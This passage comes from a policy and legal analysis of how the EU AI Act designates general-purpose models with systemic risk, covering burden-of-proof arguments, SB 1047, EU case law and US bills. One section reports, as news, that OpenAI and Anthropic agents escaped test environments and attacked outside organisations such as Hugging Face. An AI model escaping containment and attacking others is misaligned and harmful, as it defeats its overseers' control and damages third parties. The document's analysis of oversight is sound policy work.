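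The Commission can make the provider supply much of the evidence, which lightens its burden, but it still needs people who can interpret that evidence. It must check that outside experts are independent from providers, including any contracts over at least the previous 12 months, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. The regulation does not expressly exclude a member who voted for the alert, so the same person could help to raise a suspicion and then test whether it was right.

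### Fines and urgent orders

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to refusing information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for those failures.

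The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning one that appears sound on first examination. This is a fairly low standard for an order that could stop a company from selling its product. However, providers outside the systemic-risk class have fewer duties to infringe, so designation would give the Commission more grounds for an order.

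### Reassessment after six months

A provider whose model the Commission has designated as equivalent can ask the Commission to reconsider. The provider must wait six months and present "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission then decided on 1 December to keep the designation, the provider could apply again from 1 June 2028.

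The Commission must take the request into account but need not carry out a reassessment, because Article 52(5) says only that it "may". Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The provider has to produce new reasons, but Article 52(5) is unclear about who has the burden of persuasion after that. The Commission had to make the case for designation, so it would be odd if the provider had to disprove that case six months later, but the wording allows it.

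New reasons could include a fall in the number of users or better models from competitors. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong should go to court instead. New tests showing that the model never had the supposed capability are harder to classify, because they are new evidence of something that was already true. The Commission would be sensible to accept such tests, since a mistaken designation could otherwise remain in force despite the evidence against it.

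### Wide use as a reason for designation

The Act is unclear about whether the Commission can designate a model mainly because many people use it. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with an impact equivalent to that set out in an earlier condition, but that condition mentions only capabilities. The Commission says in its questions and answers that the aim is to capture models "with an impact equivalent to the most advanced models", and it includes the number of users among the criteria. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and a popular but mediocre model does not have those capabilities.

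*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that the Commission can lawfully consider reach alongside other criteria. The study focuses mainly on bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on politics or reinforces stereotypes may have little effect on any one person, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. The model doesn't have to be especially capable to do this. According to the study, reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but the milder harms are almost certainly happening already.

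They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not. Without this limit, almost every internet user would count toward the reach of the major models.

To count users, the authors propose that companies offering access to a model report each month how many people sent it more than a set number of requests. Where people do not need an account, the companies would count internet addresses instead. Developers that build products on the model would also report their users, because the model's supplier would otherwise count each developer as one customer. A start-up whose app has 200,000 users, for example, would report all 200,000. Some people would be counted twice, but the authors expect the effect to be negligible.

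Röttger and colleagues suggest requiring reports from companies with thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would be relevant to a model's classification only at a much higher number of users, probably in the millions. Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 business users is hard to compare with these numbers, since a business may have one employee using the model or offer it to a million customers.

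The proposal would give the Commission evidence it would struggle to get elsewhere. It rejects download counts and search traffic because they do not show how many people use a model, and surveys because people often do not know which version of a model they are using. But it leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to require monthly reports. If the Act does not, the Commission would have to ask companies individually, and a lack of data would favour the provider.

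The reassessment procedure is also poorly suited to changes in use. Röttger and colleagues propose reviewing a model's status regularly, perhaps monthly, as its audience grows or shrinks. But under Article 52(5), a provider that lost most of its users soon after designation would have to wait six months to ask for a reassessment.

Another problem with using reach as the main ground is that many of the duties for systemic-risk models, such as securing the model's weights against theft, have little to do with bias. The paper found that the risk-assessment duties in a draft of the Code of Practice could cover harms from reach, but that the draft emphasized advanced capabilities. Designating a popular, ordinary model would therefore impose some duties that do not address the reason for designating it. The case for using reach as supporting evidence is much stronger.

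### The argument over ESM3

ESM3, developed by EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models for designing proteins. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or biological function, and the model fills in the rest. It could help scientists design medicines, but it could also help people trying to make a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's provider should have to assess and reduce that danger.

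They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They point out that anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company offers the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters only through its service, which filters requests for safety.

The protein model ESM3 reportedly took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a tenth of the compute threshold, so the presumption does not apply. One proposal is for the Commission to designate it under Article 51(1)(b). Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a type of input and output, and it refers to the state of the art for each type. ESM3 is among the most advanced protein models, even though it cannot do everyday language tasks such as writing an email.

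The main objection is that the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Act's definition requires "significant generality", a term the Act does not explain. Qureshi and colleagues see some support for including ESM3 in Recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they learned from large amounts of data by self-supervision (for example, by predicting hidden parts of the data). ESM3 can also do several things with proteins, including generating new ones and predicting protein structure.

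But ESM3 does not process or generate human language, so it does not meet the rough test in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission chose that test because language supports an unusually wide range of abilities. The guidelines allow case-by-case assessment, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way.

The reference to biological sequences gives the Commission only limited support, because a general-purpose language model can also process DNA or protein sequences, and legislators could have had such models in mind. Whether "general-purpose" includes a model that is versatile within one science is a question of law, so judges would not give the Commission the deference they give to technical assessments. The provider could also quote the Commission's guidelines against it.

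The compute figure raises another difficulty, because Qureshi and colleagues attribute it to the smallest version. They give the training data as 771 billion tokens. The usual approximation, for one pass through the data, gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

for the smallest model, and

6 × (98 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP

for the largest. The largest model would reach the reported figure after a little over two passes through the data, while the smallest would need about 165. The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest model. The downloadable version was probably trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, which would put it below the guidelines' compute line for general-purpose models as well. This weakens the case for designating the version that worries the authors most.

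The Commission would also need better evidence of danger. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, and acknowledge that they did not validate the ratings experimentally. They also cite other researchers who doubt that current biological models add much to real-world risk. Their analysis might justify an investigation, but it probably would not meet the Commission's burden of proof.

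The authors' quickest remedy is designation, combined with new guidelines that recognise generality within a specialised field. The Commission could revise the guidelines by itself. The authors also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take longer but address the problem more directly than stretching the definition of a general-purpose model. Other options include export controls and EU biotechnology law. None of these measures would recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

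### The record to December 2026

No designation was publicly known by early December 2026, and neither was the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish. The Commission could have designated a model without publicity, because Article 52 does not require it to announce each decision. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing the list, but the Commission must keep it up to date and may leave out confidential information.

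The Commission has had its full enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It appointed the scientific panel's members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms, so no panel existed to send an alert during about the first ten months that providers' duties applied.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. The channels could help it find models that providers have not notified it about.

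Its most prominent inquiry so far concerns safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry in October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information. The AI Office asked the companies about every containment breach, any effects in the EU and what they had changed since.

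Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg, formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

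Limited staff may be one reason for the lack of designations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team can administer a presumption with fairly little work, because the provider estimates its own compute and has to argue for any exception. To designate a model under Annex XIII, the same team would have to find the model, test it and defend its conclusions in court.

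## The case for making the developer disprove the risk

Administrative convenience is one reason for a presumption, but the strongest advocates of putting the burden of proof on developers argue from safety. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the main risks from advanced AI and set a maximum probability for each. Developers would then have to show that they were keeping the risks below those limits, and could not simply point to a lack of clear evidence of danger.

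This approach comes from older industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, requires a reactor's designer to show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. For AI-enabled biological weapons, the proposal's illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000. Developers could offer evidence from the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training process, along with proof of good security, a safety culture and emergency plans.

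*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends making developers responsible for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It predicts that developers will compete to write better ones, but that would only work if customers could tell a good safety case from a bad one.

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) go furthest, proposing to prohibit development above a compute threshold unless the developer gives affirmative evidence of safety. They object to company policies that allow scaling to continue until tests find a dangerous capability, because such policies "reverse the burden of proof".

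A strict version of affirmative safety might amount to a ban. If estimates of AI risk are "highly unreliable", as Koessler and colleagues say, a developer cannot demonstrate a risk of 1 in 100,000 the way a reactor designer can demonstrate a failure rate. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research into models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

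These proposals mostly concern permission to build or release a model. The arguments for them are easier to defend when the decision is only how to classify a model, because a wrong classification burdens developers much less.

### The developer has the evidence

A developer knows what data it used, how the model scored in internal tests and which experiments failed. It also has the model and the staff who built it. The regulator may start with little more than a compute estimate.

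Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat a party's easier access to evidence as a reason to give it the burden of proof. In American income tax disputes, for example, taxpayers generally have to prove their case because they have better access to their financial records.

A power to demand documents only partly closes this gap. Hay and Spier point out that a party searching its opponent's files does not know which ones are useful, and has no reason to believe an opponent who calls a file worthless. The Commission would have the same trouble with a developer's test logs, and the AI Office has few people to read them.

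The burden of proof also affects how much evidence exists. A developer that never tests for dangerous capabilities has no test results for the regulator to find, which helps the developer if the regulator has to prove danger but counts against it if the developer has to prove that those capabilities are absent. This is probably the best form of the argument, because evidence about capabilities, unlike a tax record, does not exist until someone pays to produce it.

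Before training, the developer's advantage is smaller and consists mainly of what it knows about its earlier models and its plans for the new one.

Hay and Spier consider both access to evidence and how strongly the known facts point to the disputed one. A surgical instrument left inside a patient strongly suggests negligence, but a failed operation does not, because careful surgeons also have failures. A large training run could resemble either case, depending on how well compute predicts capability.

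### What each mistake costs

When there is no useful evidence about a model, a rule can make two mistakes. It can leave a dangerous model without extra duties, or it can impose them on a harmless one. If the aim is to minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the duties should apply by default when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that a model over the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities. L is the net loss from leaving a model with those capabilities outside the class, meaning the expected harm the duties would have prevented minus the cost of compliance. C is the cost of imposing the duties on a model without those capabilities, including evaluations, security and delay.

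Suppose p is 0.25 and C is €5 million. The right-hand side is then 0.75 × €5 million, or €3.75 million, and the default is justified once L exceeds €15 million. The duties can therefore be worth imposing by default even if three in four of the covered models are harmless.

L depends on how bad a disaster would be and how well the duties work. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €50 billion of damage, and its provider also pays €5 million to comply. If the duties halve that chance, they prevent €25 million of expected harm, so L is €20 million and the default is justified. If they reduce the chance by only a tenth, they prevent €5 million, so L is zero and the default is not justified. Supporters of the presumption therefore have to show that evaluations, security and the other duties would reduce the risk enough to justify the default.

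In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) applies similar reasoning to licences for drivers, doctors and nuclear plants. He weighs the harm avoided by stopping dangerous activities against the benefits lost by stopping harmless ones. If the possible harm is very large compared with the benefits, a regulator should refuse permission even when harm is fairly unlikely. An examiner should therefore be surer before licensing someone to carry hazardous cargo than before licensing an ordinary driver.

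The formula also gives a standard of proof. After hearing the evidence, the regulator can update p and keep the duties in place as long as p is above C / (C + L). With C at €5 million and L at €15 million, the threshold is 25%. With L at €95 million, it is 5%, so a developer would have to show that its model was at least 95% likely to lack high-impact capabilities. The Commission's "manifestly" test does not account for the cost of being wrong.

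Kaplow argues that the starting default is "immaterial" because only the strength of evidence required for a prohibition matters. But he assumes that a tribunal has evidence to assess. The default matters a great deal when nobody has tested a model, or when who bears the burden determines whether anyone tests it.

High stakes alone do not favour either side, because the answer would be the same if both C and L were ten times larger. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, C could be the whole value of a harmless model that its developer is not allowed to build. If that were €500 million and p were still 0.25, L would have to exceed €1.5 billion. Miotti and Wasil are worried about human extinction, so they could easily argue for a larger L. With more modest estimates, the same formula could justify the EU presumption but not their proposal.

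The formula can also be used to test the concern that a regulator might learn of a dangerous model too late. Suppose that without a presumption the Commission would find and designate 60% of dangerous models in time. The presumption would then prevent losses only from the other 40%, so L would have to exceed €37.5 million to justify it.

A duty to notify the Commission before training a model would solve much of this problem without moving the burden of proof, because the Commission could begin investigating early. The risk of learning about a model too late therefore supports a presumption only if the Commission could not finish its investigation before serious harm might happen, which is plausible when a company releases a model within months of starting to train it.

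### Adding the cost of evidence

Hay and Spier ask which placement of the burden of proof minimizes the cost of producing evidence. They assume that both sides know what the evidence shows, so the party with the burden pays to present it only when it supports their case. A regulator with the burden would pay to present evidence only for dangerous models, at an expected cost of p × R, where p is the probability that a model is dangerous and R is the regulator's cost of proving a case. A developer with the burden would pay only for harmless models, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, where D is the developer's cost.

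If p is 0.25, harmless models are three times as common as dangerous ones. Based on the cost of evidence alone, developers should then bear the burden of proof only if producing evidence costs them less than a third of what it costs the regulator.

But a regulator usually won't know which models are dangerous until it investigates. Hay and Spier note that a court that runs its own inquiry has to gather evidence in every case. If the regulator likewise has to pay R for every model, the developer should have the burden whenever 0.75 × D is less than R. Giving developers the burden could then be cheaper even if their cost per model is somewhat higher than the regulator's.

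The costs of mistakes and of evidence can be combined. Suppose L is €20 million, C is still €5 million, and a party with a good case fails to prove it half the time. The average costs per model, in millions of euros, are then:

| Developer's evidence cost (D) | Regulator's evidence cost (R) | Developer must rebut | Regulator must prove, and knows which models are dangerous | Regulator must prove, and has to investigate every model |
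|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If evidence costs each side €2 million, the regulator should have the burden if it is already well informed, but not if it has to investigate every model. If the developer's evidence costs €2 million and the regulator can test any model for less than about €0.9 million, the regulator should have the burden even if it has to investigate every model. That might be possible if a cheap, reliable test for the relevant capabilities existed.

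These differences matter only when L is fairly close to the break-even point. If L is €200 million and evidence costs each side €2 million, making the developer rebut the presumption still costs an average of €3.4 million per model. Making the regulator prove its case costs at least €25.5 million, nearly all of it from dangerous models that escape the duties. People who expect very large losses therefore have little reason to worry about who can produce evidence more cheaply.

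On these numbers, many developers of harmless models would probably not attempt a rebuttal. A developer with an even chance of avoiding €5 million in duties does better to accept them if the evidence would cost more than €2.5 million.

Economists have also studied whether the burden of proof changes how people behave before a dispute arises. In Hay and Spier's model it does not, provided that the legal standard is efficient and evidence is accurate and cheap enough. But Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party influences that conduct most. This finding would favour making the regulator prove, for example, that a provider neglected its duties. It is less clearly relevant to classification, which depends on what a model can do, although developers influence that through their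 choice of training data and methods.

### California's limited duty exemption

California considered letting developers decide for themselves, whereas in the EU the Commission decides on rebuttals. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The 5 June 2024 version allowed a developer to give its own model a "limited duty exemption" before training.

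The developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it significantly easier to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a safety margin and consider how others might modify the model after training.

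The legislators had already softened this provision. An April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the provision, which had been called a "positive safety determination". In June, the legislators replaced a requirement to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability with the reasonable-assurance test, which did not require full or practical certainty.

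A developer could also exempt a model that was no more capable than either a model below the compute threshold that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities or another exempt model. The second option was risky because one mistaken exemption could have supported a series of others.

The developer had to certify the basis for its decision to a new state agency under penalty of perjury, but it did not need the agency's approval. If it made a mistake in good faith, it could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and not operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

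An exemption did not protect a developer that reached the wrong conclusion because it had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or testing weaknesses. The bill treated a weakness as foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model or certain standards and testing bodies had identified it by the time of release.

Self-certification would have avoided the delays of the EU system, because a developer with a harmless model could have exempted itself from the rules before training. The state would also have needed fewer staff, because it would not have had to decide every application.

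The drawback was that a developer could train a dangerous model without the bill's security measures and discover its mistake only afterwards. If someone had stolen the model's weights by then, reporting the mistake would not have undone the theft.

Self-certification would also have returned much of the burden of proof to the state. The developer needed grounds for its exemption, but if the attorney general challenged it in court, the state would presumably have had to prove the exemption unreasonable. If the regulator decides instead, the burden stays on the developer until someone outside the company has examined the evidence.

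The exemption did not last long. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing it. The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed, and quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this a "perpetual catch-22". The Chamber said a developer could not train a model without an exemption, or justify an exemption without training the model.

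The Chamber was right that an exemption before training depended on forecasts, but it was wrong about the text, which did not require developers to claim one at that stage. They could train a model without an exemption if they followed the bill's safety requirements, and they then had to test whether the finished model qualified for one.

The committee also argued that the bill treated models above the compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely. This was a stronger objection, though it is really an argument for a fixed threshold. Under the amendments, every developer of a covered model would have had to create a governance programme and assess its model's risks. The California Legislature's records show that the bill was vetoed on 29 September 2024, so no developer used the exemption, and there is no evidence of how often companies would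 have claimed it or claimed it wrongly.

### Selective evidence

One objection to putting the burden on developers is that they will present only the tests that make their models look harmless. Hay and Spier avoid this problem by assuming that the court sees either all the evidence or none of it, on the grounds that an opponent would supply whatever a party left out. The Commission cannot easily supply the missing tests if it does not know which ones the developer ran.

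A developer can also influence results without hiding anything. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses how OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities. The model sometimes refused a task, so it was unclear whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which made overestimating the model's capability more likely than missing it.

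A developer trying to rebut a presumption of risk would have an incentive to count refusals as failures, which would lower the model's score but still be accurate under that rule. If a model completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, failed 20 and refused 50, it would score 80% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, but only 30% if refusals counted as failures.

The regulator can reduce this problem by choosing the tests and scoring rules in advance. Koessler and colleagues recommend setting risk limits before anyone estimates the risk, so that companies cannot adjust the limits to suit the results. But they warn that fixed limits give companies more reason to produce low estimates. Regulators would therefore also need to require full results and repeat some of the tests. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to describe their testing procedures in enough detail for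 others to replicate them.

Bearing the burden of proof can make it harder for a developer to hide bad results. Hay and Spier give the example of a defendant who could show the court perfectly reliable evidence, such as an undisputed video recording, and would lose without it. If the defendant does not show it, the court can infer that it is unfavourable. Similarly, if the Commission published a list of required tests, it could hold a missing result against the provider, though it could not draw that inference about a test it did not know existed.

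Making the regulator prove its case would not remove the problem, because the regulator would still rely heavily on the developer's records. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers make judgement calls and require them to explain each choice. This would make companies easier to compare, but outside experts would still have to check the results.

The cost of checking weakens the economic case for the presumption. Suppose evidence costs each side €2 million, as in the third row of the table, and the regulator spends another €1 million verifying each model. The average cost of making developers rebut the presumption rises from €3.4 million to €4.4 million, just under the €4.5 million cost of having the regulator investigate every model. If developers of dangerous models also spent €2 million each on misleading rebuttals, the average would reach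 €4.9 million, even if the regulator caught every one.

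## The case for making the regulator prove the risk

The opposing view is that a public authority should have to justify any burden it places on a company, including classification. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argued more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. On this view, a regulator would have to show that a model has dangerous capabilities before giving its developer extra duties.

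One reason to put the burden of proof on the state is that officials have lopsided incentives. The public may blame a regulator for a disaster caused by a model it left alone, but few people will notice if it imposes needless duties on a harmless one. Having to prove the risk would discourage excessive caution.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a related principle. It protects the freedom to conduct a business and requires limits on that freedom to be necessary and proportionate. A legislature can still justify a general rule with evidence about large models as a group, so the Commission does not have to prove its case model by model.

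### Scale is not wrongdoing

A large training run takes a lot of money and chips, but it isn't evidence that a company did anything wrong. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. The researcher Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support rules based on compute thresholds.

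The duties that follow from crossing the threshold, such as testing and incident reporting, do not imply that the provider is at fault, so this objection is less powerful than it would be if crossing the threshold were an offence. Large banks likewise face stricter rules than small ones because their failure would do more damage, not because they have misbehaved. The better form of the objection is that compute picks out the wrong models, and whether it does depends on the evidence about compute and capability.

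### The cost of a rebuttal

A right of rebuttal is worth more to a company that can afford to use it. Suppose a good case costs $2 million to prepare. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs $7 million in computing, so the rebuttal would add about 29% to that bill. For a $70 million run, it would add about 3%. The larger developer probably also has lawyers and a testing team already. If only large companies contest their classification, the regulated class could include harmless models whose developers could not afford a rebuttal.

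Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, face further difficulties. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so classification adds more duties for their providers than for others. Open-weight developers may also earn little from the model itself, and a convincing rebuttal would probably have to cover what other people could do by modifying it.

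Safety is a reason to be strict with open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. But once the weights are public, the regulator can test the model without the developer's help, which weakens one of the main arguments for putting the burden of proof on the developer. That argument still applies before release, when the regulator has no better access to an open-weight model than to any other.

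Legislators can also reduce costs for smaller firms without moving the burden of proof. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would require continuing independent assessments of risk controls only for the largest developers. These are companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

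European legislators have responded to complaints about cost in another part of the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the "overregulation" of high-risk AI systems, which include those the Act lists by use. Amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the deadline for the listed systems from August 2026 to December 2027, though Raposo considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". The same reform left the systemic-risk duties unchanged, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

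### European limits on presumptions

If no provider could ever rebut the presumption, the law would in effect have a fixed threshold, and providers would be paying for a procedure that could not help them. It is too early to conclude that the presumption works this way, because no rebuttal is publicly known to have failed. Critics can still point to the Commission's "manifestly" test and to the lack of test results before training. European courts have considered similar complaints about other presumptions, usually in cases about penalties.

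In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of Amosi Salabiaku, who had collected a padlocked trunk at a Paris airport and taken it through customs. It contained 10 kilograms of cannabis. He said he had been expecting a parcel of food, and one with his name on it later turned up in Brussels. A French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the charge of importing drugs, but upheld his conviction for smuggling because French customs law presumed that anyone possessing contraband was responsible for it.

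The European court accepted the conviction. It held that the presumption of innocence does not forbid presumptions in criminal law, but that states must keep them "within reasonable limits", taking account of what is at stake and preserving the rights of the defence. The French courts had stayed within those limits because they had examined the circumstances instead of convicting the accused automatically, and had left room for a defence, such as an unavoidable error.

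The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar approach to company groups in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009). The Commission had fined Akzo Nobel companies over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive, and held the parent company liable for its subsidiaries. Akzo Nobel argued that the Commission needed more evidence than the parent's shareholding. The court disagreed, ruling that once the Commission proves that a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, it may presume that the parent exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary. The parent can rebut this with evidence that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market.

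Two years later, in *Elf Aquitaine v Commission*, a parent company complained that nobody could rebut this presumption in practice. The court replied that a presumption is acceptable if it is proportionate to a legitimate aim, the company can offer evidence against it and the rights of the defence are protected. A presumption is not irrebuttable merely because it is hard to rebut. The court also reasoned that the companies themselves would normally have the evidence about who controlled a subsidiary.

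The court still annulled the decision against Elf Aquitaine, the parent company, because the Commission had not given adequate reasons. Elf Aquitaine had made detailed arguments that its subsidiary was independent, and the Commission had answered with little more than assertions.

### Do these limits apply to risk duties?

All three judgments upheld the presumption itself, even though the companies faced large fines and Salabiaku had a criminal conviction. They would be weak support for an argument that a presumption is unfair merely because it leads to testing and reporting duties. The presumption of innocence does not directly protect a provider from classification, because classification does not accuse the provider of an offence.

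It could matter if the Commission fined a provider for neglecting its systemic-risk duties. A provider that denied ever being in the class would be disputing an element of the infringement that the compute presumption helps the Commission to establish. The provider could then argue that *Salabiaku* and *Elf Aquitaine* entitle it to have its evidence on capabilities considered, perhaps even if it had left that evidence out of its notification.

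The duty to give reasons applies in full here too, because it covers the Commission's decisions generally and not just penalties. If a provider submits scaling results for six smaller models and the Commission rejects its argument, saying only that the training run was large, a court could annul the rejection without deciding whether the model was among the most advanced.

The comparison is weaker on the factual basis for each presumption. A company that owns all of another company's shares almost always has the power to control it. Training compute is a less reliable guide to whether a model matches the most advanced ones, particularly as those models improve, and a court considering proportionality would want to know how reliable it is.

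A parent company trying to rebut the *Akzo* presumption can look for board minutes, emails and records of who set prices, whereas an AI provider that must submit its arguments before training has no finished model to test. The provider still knows more than the Commission does, but the reasoning in *Elf Aquitaine* fits less well when the best evidence does not exist yet. The provider's strongest legal argument would therefore be for another chance to present evidence after training, which is a much smaller demand than moving the burden of proof to the Commission.

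### Anthropic's draft bill

In the United States, the recent argument about the burden of proof has mostly been about restricting models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, called for the government to have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, and for rules that guard against government overreach. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Because coverage would depend on those figures, the government would not have to prove that a model was dangerous before requiring independent tests.

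On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the conditions for blocking a model's release or use. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

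Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove the risk to a federal court. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

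If an evaluator found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The department would then have to build its own case and persuade a judge, and the draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending the model in the meantime. If the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, the developer would be free to release the model.

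The best argument for this arrangement is that a government could abuse the power to block models. Hashim, though very critical of the draft, says "a capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic. An official with a grudge could call a model dangerous and cost its developer months of sales. Requiring an independent judge to approve the order would guard against that, even if the judge weighed both the harm of blocking the model and the harm of releasing it. The draft has the judge weigh only the harm of blocking it, which is much harder to defend.

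Anthropic responded to the criticism within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Cimino said that the draft had put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. The revision he promised did not concern the government's burden of proof. Anthropic had apparently not published a new text by early December 2026.

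The issue has also come up in the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing a bill, according to Semafor. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relays Punchbowl's reporting from unnamed sources, attributes a delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

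### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, the main competitor to Anthropic's draft, also puts the burden of proof on the government but lets it act before meeting that burden. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

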